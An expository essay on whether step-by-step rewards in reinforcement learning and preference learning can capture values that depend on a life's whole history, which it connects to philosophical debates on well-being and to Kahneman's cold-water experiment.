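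A learner that wrongly assumes that people judge by partial return can still learn good behavior. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that if people judge by regret, such a learner infers each action's advantage over the best available action and treats it as a reward. The best action in every state therefore has a reward of 0. If the learner infers the advantages exactly, the optimal policies stay the same, but the rewards no longer show what is good. For example, if a person can choose the quality of each day in the three-day life, all three days of the life 011 would have a reward of 0, because that life has the highest possible value.

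Regret also depends on what people believe will happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right. The person mistakenly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, and so prefers a move to the left. A learner that is built on the true layout and models the person as knowing it will assign value to the left edge itself.

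Marklund and Van Roy instead model a judgment as the partial return plus the person's estimate of the future return. They prove that, under certain conditions, this model recovers the person's goals even if their beliefs are wrong. In a simulation, two people with the same goal but different beliefs made different choices, and the method recovered their common reward from about 15,000 choices per person. The theorem assumes finitely many states and a person who expects the influence of the starting point to fade. Full-history states don't meet the second condition, because the first day remains part of every later state.

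When the state is the full history, the method can't separate rewards from expectations if people compare only the beginnings of lives. We can take any function Φ of the history that is zero at the start, add the change in Φ at each step to that step's reward, and subtract Φ from the estimate of the future, and every judgment stays the same. To separate rewards from expectations, a person would have to judge day 3 of the life 011 on its own while remembering day 1, which the bonus depends on. They might give day 3 a 1 because it was good, or a 2 because it also completed an improvement.

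Wording and presentation can influence which of these judgments people make. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the same delivery task. When the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, people's choices matched the displayed measure more closely, although nobody told them to use it. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, but this experiment had only nine people per group.

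In all these experiments with people, the researchers first taught the subjects Markov rewards, so they could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. For a non-additive value on full histories, many sets of step rewards represent the value equally well, so there is no single correct set to compare with.

*SP3O* (2026) addresses the problem with partial return by assuming that people take into account the expected results of continuing with the policy they are watching, without needing to know the best policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) responds by comparing full trajectories instead of segments, even though this makes it harder to tell which steps were responsible.

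Step scores for language models have a similar ambiguity. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the step is correct, but notes that other researchers use the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the chance of future success and also considers how steps depend on one another. If a model makes an arithmetic error that it almost always corrects later, the step is incorrect but the chance of success is still high, so readers need to know which definition a score of 0.9 follows. Even correctness can depend on the past. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses labels that mark only the first error because it may be unclear what counts as correct after that.

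### If reward is only an instrument

Someone could reply that none of this is a loss. Abel and colleagues distinguish what a task is from how to convey it to an agent, and suggest treating reward only as a way to convey it. On this view, U defines the task and the step rewards convey it. When a publisher pays an author in three installments, nobody assumes that the largest one pays for the best chapters. Similarly, a reward of 3 on the last day doesn't have to mean that day was three times as good as an ordinary good day.

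The reply is even stronger because choices don't determine step rewards for additive values either. If someone just counts good days, a single terminal reward represents their choices as well as a reward of 1 per good day does. We prefer the daily rewards because they are simpler, or because we already think of each good day as worth something. The choices alone never gave step rewards a meaning, so state augmentation can't take it away.

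This is a good answer for anyone who uses rewards only to rank policies. According to Sorg's results, the choice between equivalent rewards can still matter for an agent with limited abilities, but a designer can choose between them by testing which ones help the agent learn. The answer doesn't help someone who wants to know from the reward how good a particular day was, or to reuse the number elsewhere.

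It also assumes that every run finishes. If the life 011 stopped after day 2, the four rules in the table would give it totals of 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. When runs can stop early, the rules no longer represent the same preferences, so the designer has to decide how good the shorter life is.

### What would restore the meaning

Assigning values to unfinished lives is one way to make the step rewards unique, as in the framework of Bowling and colleagues. Suppose a two-day life also gets a bonus for ending better than it began, so that 01 is worth 2. If each day's reward is the value it adds, the days of 011 earn 0, 2 and 1. The days of 010 earn 0, 2 and −1, because the bad last day removes the bonus. These rewards have a clear meaning and can represent any trajectory value, but they measure a day's effect on the life so far, so a bad day can earn 0 or −1 depending on what came before it.

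A convention can also make the rewards unique. If a bad day must always earn 0, whatever came before, only the first rule in the table qualifies. The same convention gives unique rewards for any way of valuing a three-day life, apart from a constant that the person receives at the start. But these rewards need not measure how good each day was. For example, suppose a life is worth 1 if its sequence of good and bad days is the same backwards, and 0 otherwise. If the second day is bad, a good last day earns 1 after a good first day and −1 after a bad one.

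We can recover immediate worth by fixing in advance which features of the present a reward may depend on. In Sorg's grid experiment, the agent's reward could depend only on its current level of hunger. In the three-day life, suppose a reward may depend only on the day number and that day's quality, and a bad day earns 0. Then a good day 3 has the same reward in every life, and a reviewer can check that reward without knowing the past.

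But these rewards can't represent U, and neither can rewards that depend on adjacent days, as the exchange test showed. If the designer adds the first day's quality to the permitted features, the rewards can represent U, but the reward for day 3 is again partly about day 1. Fixing the features therefore brings back the original restriction, because the rewards can represent only values that are additive in those features.

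The designer can avoid this restriction by allowing part of the total to be something other than the worth of a moment. Suppose the person rates each day separately, and the ratings for 011 are 0, 1 and 1. The remaining 1 in the total is a bonus for the shape of the whole life. A learning algorithm must still receive that bonus at some step, but the designer can record it separately from the day's rating. This requires evidence of how good each day was that doesn't come from the value of the whole life. Whether people have such momentary well-being is a question for theories of well-being.

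## Do theories of well-being make the same move?

Philosophers of well-being usually assume that a person has a level of well-being at each moment. They disagree about whether the value of a whole life is the sum of those levels. Some defend the sum by counting a moment's relation to the past as part of that moment, much as state augmentation adds the past to the present state. But momentary well-being is supposed to measure how someone is doing at the time, so we can have evidence about it other than the value of the whole life.

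In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* (2018), Bramble uses the name additivism for the view that a life's value is the sum of its momentary well-being, or the area under a graph of well-being against age. Its leading defenders, Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, are both hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. Bramble argues that only whole lives have well-being, not moments, days or years. A single terminal reward suits that view, because earlier moments have no well-being for a reward to measure.

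Additivism is often part of a broader position called atomism. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* (2016), describes atomists as people who accept three claims:

- Momentary well-being is more basic than the well-being of longer periods.
- How well off someone is at a time depends only on that time.
- The order of moments doesn't matter when we combine them.

Holists reject at least one of these.

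### Two lives with the same sum

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) gives the best-known argument against additivism. It compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and early struggles, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in misery. Velleman supposes that each moment in one life has a counterpart in the other with the same level of well-being, so the two sums are equal. He thinks most people would still consider the life that improves better.

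*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes a numerical example from Larry Temkin. One life consists of five twenty-year periods at well-being levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a second life has the same levels in reverse. Both add up to 250. If the second life ended at 12 instead of 10, additivism would rank it higher than the first.

These examples count against summing well-being over time with equal weights, but a fixed time preference could also explain them. Michael Slote defended a preference of this kind for goods that come late. In response, Velleman imagines a politician who knows only that ten years of success will come either in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent until he learned that the later success would complete a slow climb, while the earlier one would come just before a collapse. If so, his preference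 depends on how the periods are related, and timing alone doesn't explain it.

Another of Velleman's cases compares two lives with equal well-being at every moment, so even the order of good and bad times is the same. Both include ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happiness. In one, the person divorces, remarries happily, and regards the first marriage as a dead loss. In the other, the person becomes happy with the same partner and regards the unhappy years as the foundation of that happiness. Velleman prefers the second life because its bad years were redeemed.

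We can apply the exchange test to this case. Call the possible partners A and B, suppose they are otherwise alike, and name each life by the partner in the unhappy decade and then the partner in the happy years. If Velleman is right, AA and BB are both better than AB and BA, so

U(AA) + U(BB) > U(AB) + U(BA).

The value is therefore not additive in partners. But all four lives have the same level of well-being at every moment, so no function of those levels can distinguish them. An agent with this value would have to remember what happened, not just how well each day went. The value U of the three-day life is simpler, because it depends only on the quality of the days.

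Velleman argues that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, and so change how much they contribute to the value of the life. An election victory makes a politician's years of toil worthwhile. A lottery win that lets him retire early might leave him just as well off from day to day, but it makes the toil unnecessary.

Velleman also rejects the reverse procedure of dividing a life's value among its moments. Such a division is always arithmetically possible, as the full-history construction shows, but he denies that the resulting numbers would measure how well the person was doing at each moment.

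### The integral of experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use axioms to defend a sum. They distinguish decision utility, the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is. For example, a man with severe amnesia might own two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so the toasters have the same decision utility even though they differ in experienced utility.

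The basic quantity is instant utility, the pleasure or pain of a single moment, which researchers can estimate from reports made at the time or from physiological signs. A utility profile records it over an episode. Three axioms say how the total utility of a profile should behave:

1. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change a profile's total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any time never lowers the total.
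3. When two profiles are joined, replacing one of them with a profile of higher total utility raises the total of the whole.

The third axiom implies separability, which means what comes before or after a period doesn't affect whether one way of spending it is better than another. Value U breaks this axiom if each day's quality is its instant utility, for the same reason it breaks the memoryless axiom.

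Given a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of profiles, Kahneman and colleagues proved that the axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a non-decreasing function with v(0) = 0. A further axiom makes v unnecessary, so that the integral of instant utility itself gives the ranking. It requires that adding the same amount of instant utility to two profiles, for equally long periods, never changes which is better.

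The proof first divides time into at least three equal periods. Separability then allows the ranking to be written as a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …, with a separate function for each period. By the first axiom, a pleasant hour followed by a neutral one is worth as much as a neutral hour followed by a pleasant one, since both are worth the same as the pleasant hour alone. The functions must therefore all be the same. Total utility then depends only on how much time a person spends at each level, and in this sense the theory is time-neutral. Time neutrality is also built into the definition of a profile, which has no dates and leaves out gaps between episodes.

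In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) considers separability and time neutrality the most questionable parts of the theory. He objects to time neutrality by suggesting that someone might reasonably give more weight to a pleasant evening than to an unpleasant morning. Fixed weights of this kind would violate time neutrality but not additivity.

Separability would be implausible for events, because whether a strenuous walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues therefore apply the axioms to instant utilities, and require these to include "all order effects and interactions between outcomes". If tennis makes the walk exhausting, the walk's instant utility must already be lower. Instant utility must also reflect any anticipation of what comes next. They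 compare this with the approach of economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who redefined outcomes as combinations of present and past consumption.

An example from Mitrouchev shows how the requirement works. John's enjoyment is 6 during a football game and 7 during the beer he drinks afterward, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, his enjoyment is 5 during the beer and −3 during the game, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev thinks this makes separability counterintuitive, but the order affects the total only by changing the instant utilities, which the axiom permits. A counterexample would need two orders with the same instant utilities and different values. Velleman's rising and falling lives are such a counterexample if their levels are instant utilities and we share his judgment.

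The requirement has more content than the full-history construction because researchers can try to measure instant utility. In the life 001, if the person enjoys the last day more because the first day was bad, and so reports 0, 0 and 2, the sum includes the bonus. If the person instead reports 0, 0 and 1, and would also have reported 1 on the last day after a good first day, the sum includes no bonus. Someone who still prefers 001 to 100 is then either making a mistake or valuing something besides experience. Kahneman and colleagues allow for the second possibility by applying their theory only where a separate value judgment makes experienced utility the right criterion.

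### Can we judge an episode on its own?

In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) asks when anyone could make that separate judgment and proposes two conditions. The first, comprehensiveness, is that the measure captures everything relevant in the person's experience at each moment. Patients who rate their pain during a medical procedure may also feel fear or hope, which a pain scale could miss.

The second condition, personal independence, is that the episode would contribute the same amount to any life. Most episodes seem to fail it. A person looks forward to a party for days and remembers it for years, so its effects extend far beyond the evening. Measuring for longer captures more of these effects, but only measuring the whole life captures them all. Read provisionally concludes that we may seldom be able to make the judgment with confidence, except about entire lives and with better instruments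 than we have.

This is a serious problem for comparing medical procedures or holidays by their total utility. It doesn't refute additivism about whole lives, because the value of a life could still be an integral over all its moments. Read's example of Vincent van Gogh goes further. Van Gogh might have preferred his life of struggle to an unremarkable but happier one, even if a perfect instrument had measured every moment of both. If so, the integral leaves out something other than experience.

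### Moving the shape of a life into its moments

Raibley cites a distinction from the philosopher A. C. Ewing that helps sort the replies to Velleman. A relation between the parts of a life might add value to the whole without changing the value of any part, or it might change the value of the parts. Velleman takes the first view, but additivists who want to respect his judgment need the second.

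Dorsey argues that the shape of a life matters because an upward slope is a sign of valuable relations between events, such as those that make up a successful long-term project. He doesn't think the slope is good in itself. To support this, he describes two weekends. In one, a person has a great Friday evening but drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and only slightly better on Sunday. In the other, the drinking happened on Thursday, so Friday is awful, Saturday slightly better and Sunday great. Dorsey sees no difference in value between the two weekends, even if the person existed only for those three days.

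The weekends are roughly the lives 100 and 001, which U values at 1 and 2. Dorsey would therefore reject U as a general account of three-day lives, and would expect a bonus only if something valuable connected the days. He also thinks that if a machine gives two people nothing but simple pleasure all their lives, their lives are equally good even if one person's pleasure slowly increases and the other's slowly decreases. Similarly, he thinks a later high point alone doesn't make the life of a baseball manager who won the championship in his seventies better than that of a football star who peaked at 33.

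Not everyone shares these intuitions. Joshua Glasgow, who thinks that losing well-being is bad in itself, accepts that the improving weekend is better. But Dorsey's account explains something, because it has consequences for cases other than the one that prompted it, and people can disagree about whether those consequences are right.

Dorsey then argues that the value of such relations can be part of momentary well-being. Winning the Heisman Trophy, the top award in American college football, is better for an athlete who worked towards it for years than for someone who won it by accident. If the years of work make the moment of winning worth more to the athlete, a sum over moments can include that extra value.

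Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, develop a similar idea more fully. They define comprehensive momentary well-being as a function of three things:

- discrete well-being, which is what the moment offers apart from the other two
- retrospective well-being, which is the value the present has in light of the past
- expectational well-being, which depends on what the person expects, or could expect, of the future.

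For Hersch and Weltman, the value of a life is the sum of the well-being at each of its moments, and well-being at one moment can depend on what happens at others. In one of their examples, an actor wins an Academy Award in 2005 after toiling in obscurity since 1980. The award is worth more because of those years, whether or not the actor ever thinks about them. Any pattern can count if a theory of well-being treats it as valuable. In another example, someone taps one cat on the nose on Monday, two on Tuesday and three on Wednesday. If the sequence makes Wednesday's taps more valuable, the extra value is part of Wednesday's well-being.

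Suppose the bonus in the life 001 stands for a relation that these authors would consider valuable, such as an early hardship that makes a later success possible. The table shows where each view could put the bonus.

| View | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Life as a whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Bradley | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Velleman | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dorsey (one possible division) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
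| Hersch and Weltman (ignoring expectations) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Feldman and Bradley give no bonus, because they suspect that people who prefer such lives are mistaking a better story for a better life. The other three views agree on the total. Dorsey acknowledges that his view and Velleman's can rank all lives the same way, so we couldn't tell which is right from choices between lives, just as we can't determine per-step rewards from choices. We would need evidence about day 3 itself to decide between the views.

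Kahneman and colleagues look for that evidence in reports made at the time. Hersch and Weltman can't rely on such reports, because retrospective well-being need not be felt, and they don't propose another way to measure it. When a critic describes lives that a sum seems to rank wrongly, Hersch and Weltman often change the values they assign to moments. If childhood seems to matter little to the value of a life, they give its goods small values. If a very long, barely tolerable life seems worse than a short, excellent one, they suggest a logarithmic scale that makes excellent moments worth vastly more. The sum then agrees with the judgment only because they chose the values to fit it, and they haven't explained the judgment itself.

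Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* (2019), raises a related problem for Dorsey. The problem concerns two lives, one rising and one falling, with equal sums of momentary well-being. If those sums leave out the value of relations, then including it makes them unequal. The rising life is then better simply because it contains more well-being, so the original puzzle disappears. If the sums already include the value of relations, additivism implies that the lives are equally good, which contradicts the judgment that Dorsey wanted to explain.

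Hersch and Weltman accept the first option and say that nobody can change the slope of a life while keeping the area under the curve the same. An additivist could also say that the lives are equal only before the adjustment for relations. Brown replies that this description already assumes Dorsey's view, so the example can't support that view. The first option is not absurd, since a good explanation often removes a puzzle. But the adjustment then needs independent support, such as Dorsey's appeal to our judgments about the accidental trophy winner.

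### Does well-being at a time depend only on that time?

The second atomist claim, that nothing at other times affects how well off a person is now, would rule out Dorsey's proposal. Bradley defends the claim by asking what is good in the most basic way. Suppose pleasure were good only if the person had earned it. A complete explanation of its value would then have to mention the earning, so the basic good would be earned pleasure rather than pleasure alone, and the value of earned pleasure would depend only on its own properties.

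In a reply that Raibley reports, Dorsey and Jens Johansson point out that a basic good could be a complex situation that extends over time, such as a desire today together with its fulfillment next year. Its value might depend entirely on its own properties without belonging to any single moment. Bradley's argument about basic goods therefore doesn't establish the claim about moments.

The claim is most persuasive about the future. Brown imagines a trophy winner who behaves so insufferably at an anniversary party a year later that all his friends leave him. It seems wrong to conclude that he was doing less well when he won than he appeared to be. Dorsey accepts that later events can affect earlier well-being, but says his argument doesn't depend on this. Brown thinks it does, because later success can make an early hardship less bad, and an additivist has to assign that improvement to some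 moment.

The full-history construction suggests how an additivist can avoid making a day's value depend on later events. If a good third day redeems a bad first day, the additivist can assign the whole improvement to day 3 and leave day 1 at 0, which gives the same total. The additivist only has to give up the idea that the first day itself went better than it seemed.

Hersch and Weltman take this approach. They hold that the future affects present well-being only through expectations, and compare this with how we price investments by their expected rather than actual returns. They also try to keep the atomist claim for the past by arguing that the actor's well-being in 2005 depends on a present fact, that the actor once toiled in obscurity.

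A full-history state works in the same way. But every past event creates a present fact of this kind, so the claim no longer excludes any influence of the past. Two actors could be alike in every other way today, and one could still be better off because of something that happened twenty years ago, which the claim originally seemed to rule out.

Hersch and Weltman consider the objection that their theory is empty because it fits every view of well-being. They answer that it excludes views on which actual future events affect present well-being. This restricts when value occurs, but it hardly restricts how valuable a life can be. Any correction to a life's total value can be made by adjusting well-being at later moments, just as changes in score can add up to any trajectory value. For example, if a happy period seems to add nothing to a life, Hersch and Weltman suggest subtracting its value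 from the person's later well-being.

Events after death are an exception. Suppose a physicist dies before finishing his life's work, and his students never complete it. His life has no later moment to which the loss could be assigned. Hersch and Weltman accept that the students' failure doesn't make his life worse, unless a theory allows people to have well-being after they die.

### The cold-water experiment

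Some preferences that depend on the past look more like mistakes, such as those that follow the peak–end rule. People who follow this rule judge an experience by the average of its peak and its end, and give almost no weight to how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every minute. The patients' later ratings of the procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak–end average but only 0.03 with the procedure's duration, although the procedures varied widely in length (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13).

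In 1993, Kahneman and three other researchers tested whether the rule also affects choices. Each of 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial used the other hand and began the same way, then continued for 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15 °C. Half of the participants did the short trial first. Everyone recorded their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14, and later chose which trial to repeat.

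Of 69 people, 46 chose the long trial, which had more pain. If everyone had chosen at random, a majority this large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. Of the 21 who had reported a clear drop in pain during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11 who recorded their pain. The remaining 37 people did the experiment without recording their pain, and 65% of them chose the long trial.

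In the group with a clear drop, average pain was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain was worst at 60 seconds, the peak–end average is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one. The long trial therefore leaves a better memory, although it contains all the pain of the short trial and 30 seconds more.

An agent that keeps a running maximum of pain can have this preference. Let the score of a history be minus its peak–end average, and let the reward be the change in score. The extra 30 seconds then earn −6.45 − (−8.5) = 2.05, so an agent that maximizes reward keeps its hand in the water. But this construction doesn't show whether someone should want to satisfy the preference.

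Kahneman and colleagues call it an error. Their axioms imply that adding an unpleasant period can't make an episode better. They also have evidence that the participants weren't pursuing some other goal. Everyone took their hand out as soon as they were allowed to, nobody described the last 30 seconds as pleasant, and relief was stronger after the short trial. Most participants could correctly say how long the trials had lasted. In unpublished experiments, people who saw descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. This last result is the strongest evidence, because it suggests that people abandon the preference once they see what it involves.

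The case is still not conclusive, because remembering is also an experience. A milder memory might be worth 30 seconds of discomfort, as Read's condition of personal independence implies. This matters more for medical procedures. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and those patients remembered the procedure more favorably. The researchers wanted to know whether better memories would make patients more willing to have another examination. If so, the longer procedure could be the better choice, even though it adds discomfort.

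Velleman's preference for the rising life also gives special importance to how things end, but many readers share it even after he describes both lives side by side. Something close to the peak–end rule can be defensible for whole lives too. Raibley suggests that someone might rationally prefer a 75-year life with 10,000 units of pleasure and an intense peak at the end to an even 100-year life with 10,010 units. The same memory variables and reward formula could describe both this preference and the choice of the long cold-water trial. To decide whether either is a mistake, we have to ask whether people still make the same choice after comparing the options directly, and whether anything besides the pleasure and pain of each moment matters in that case.

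Kahneman later changed his mind about the second question. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said people care less about being happy from moment to moment than about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives.
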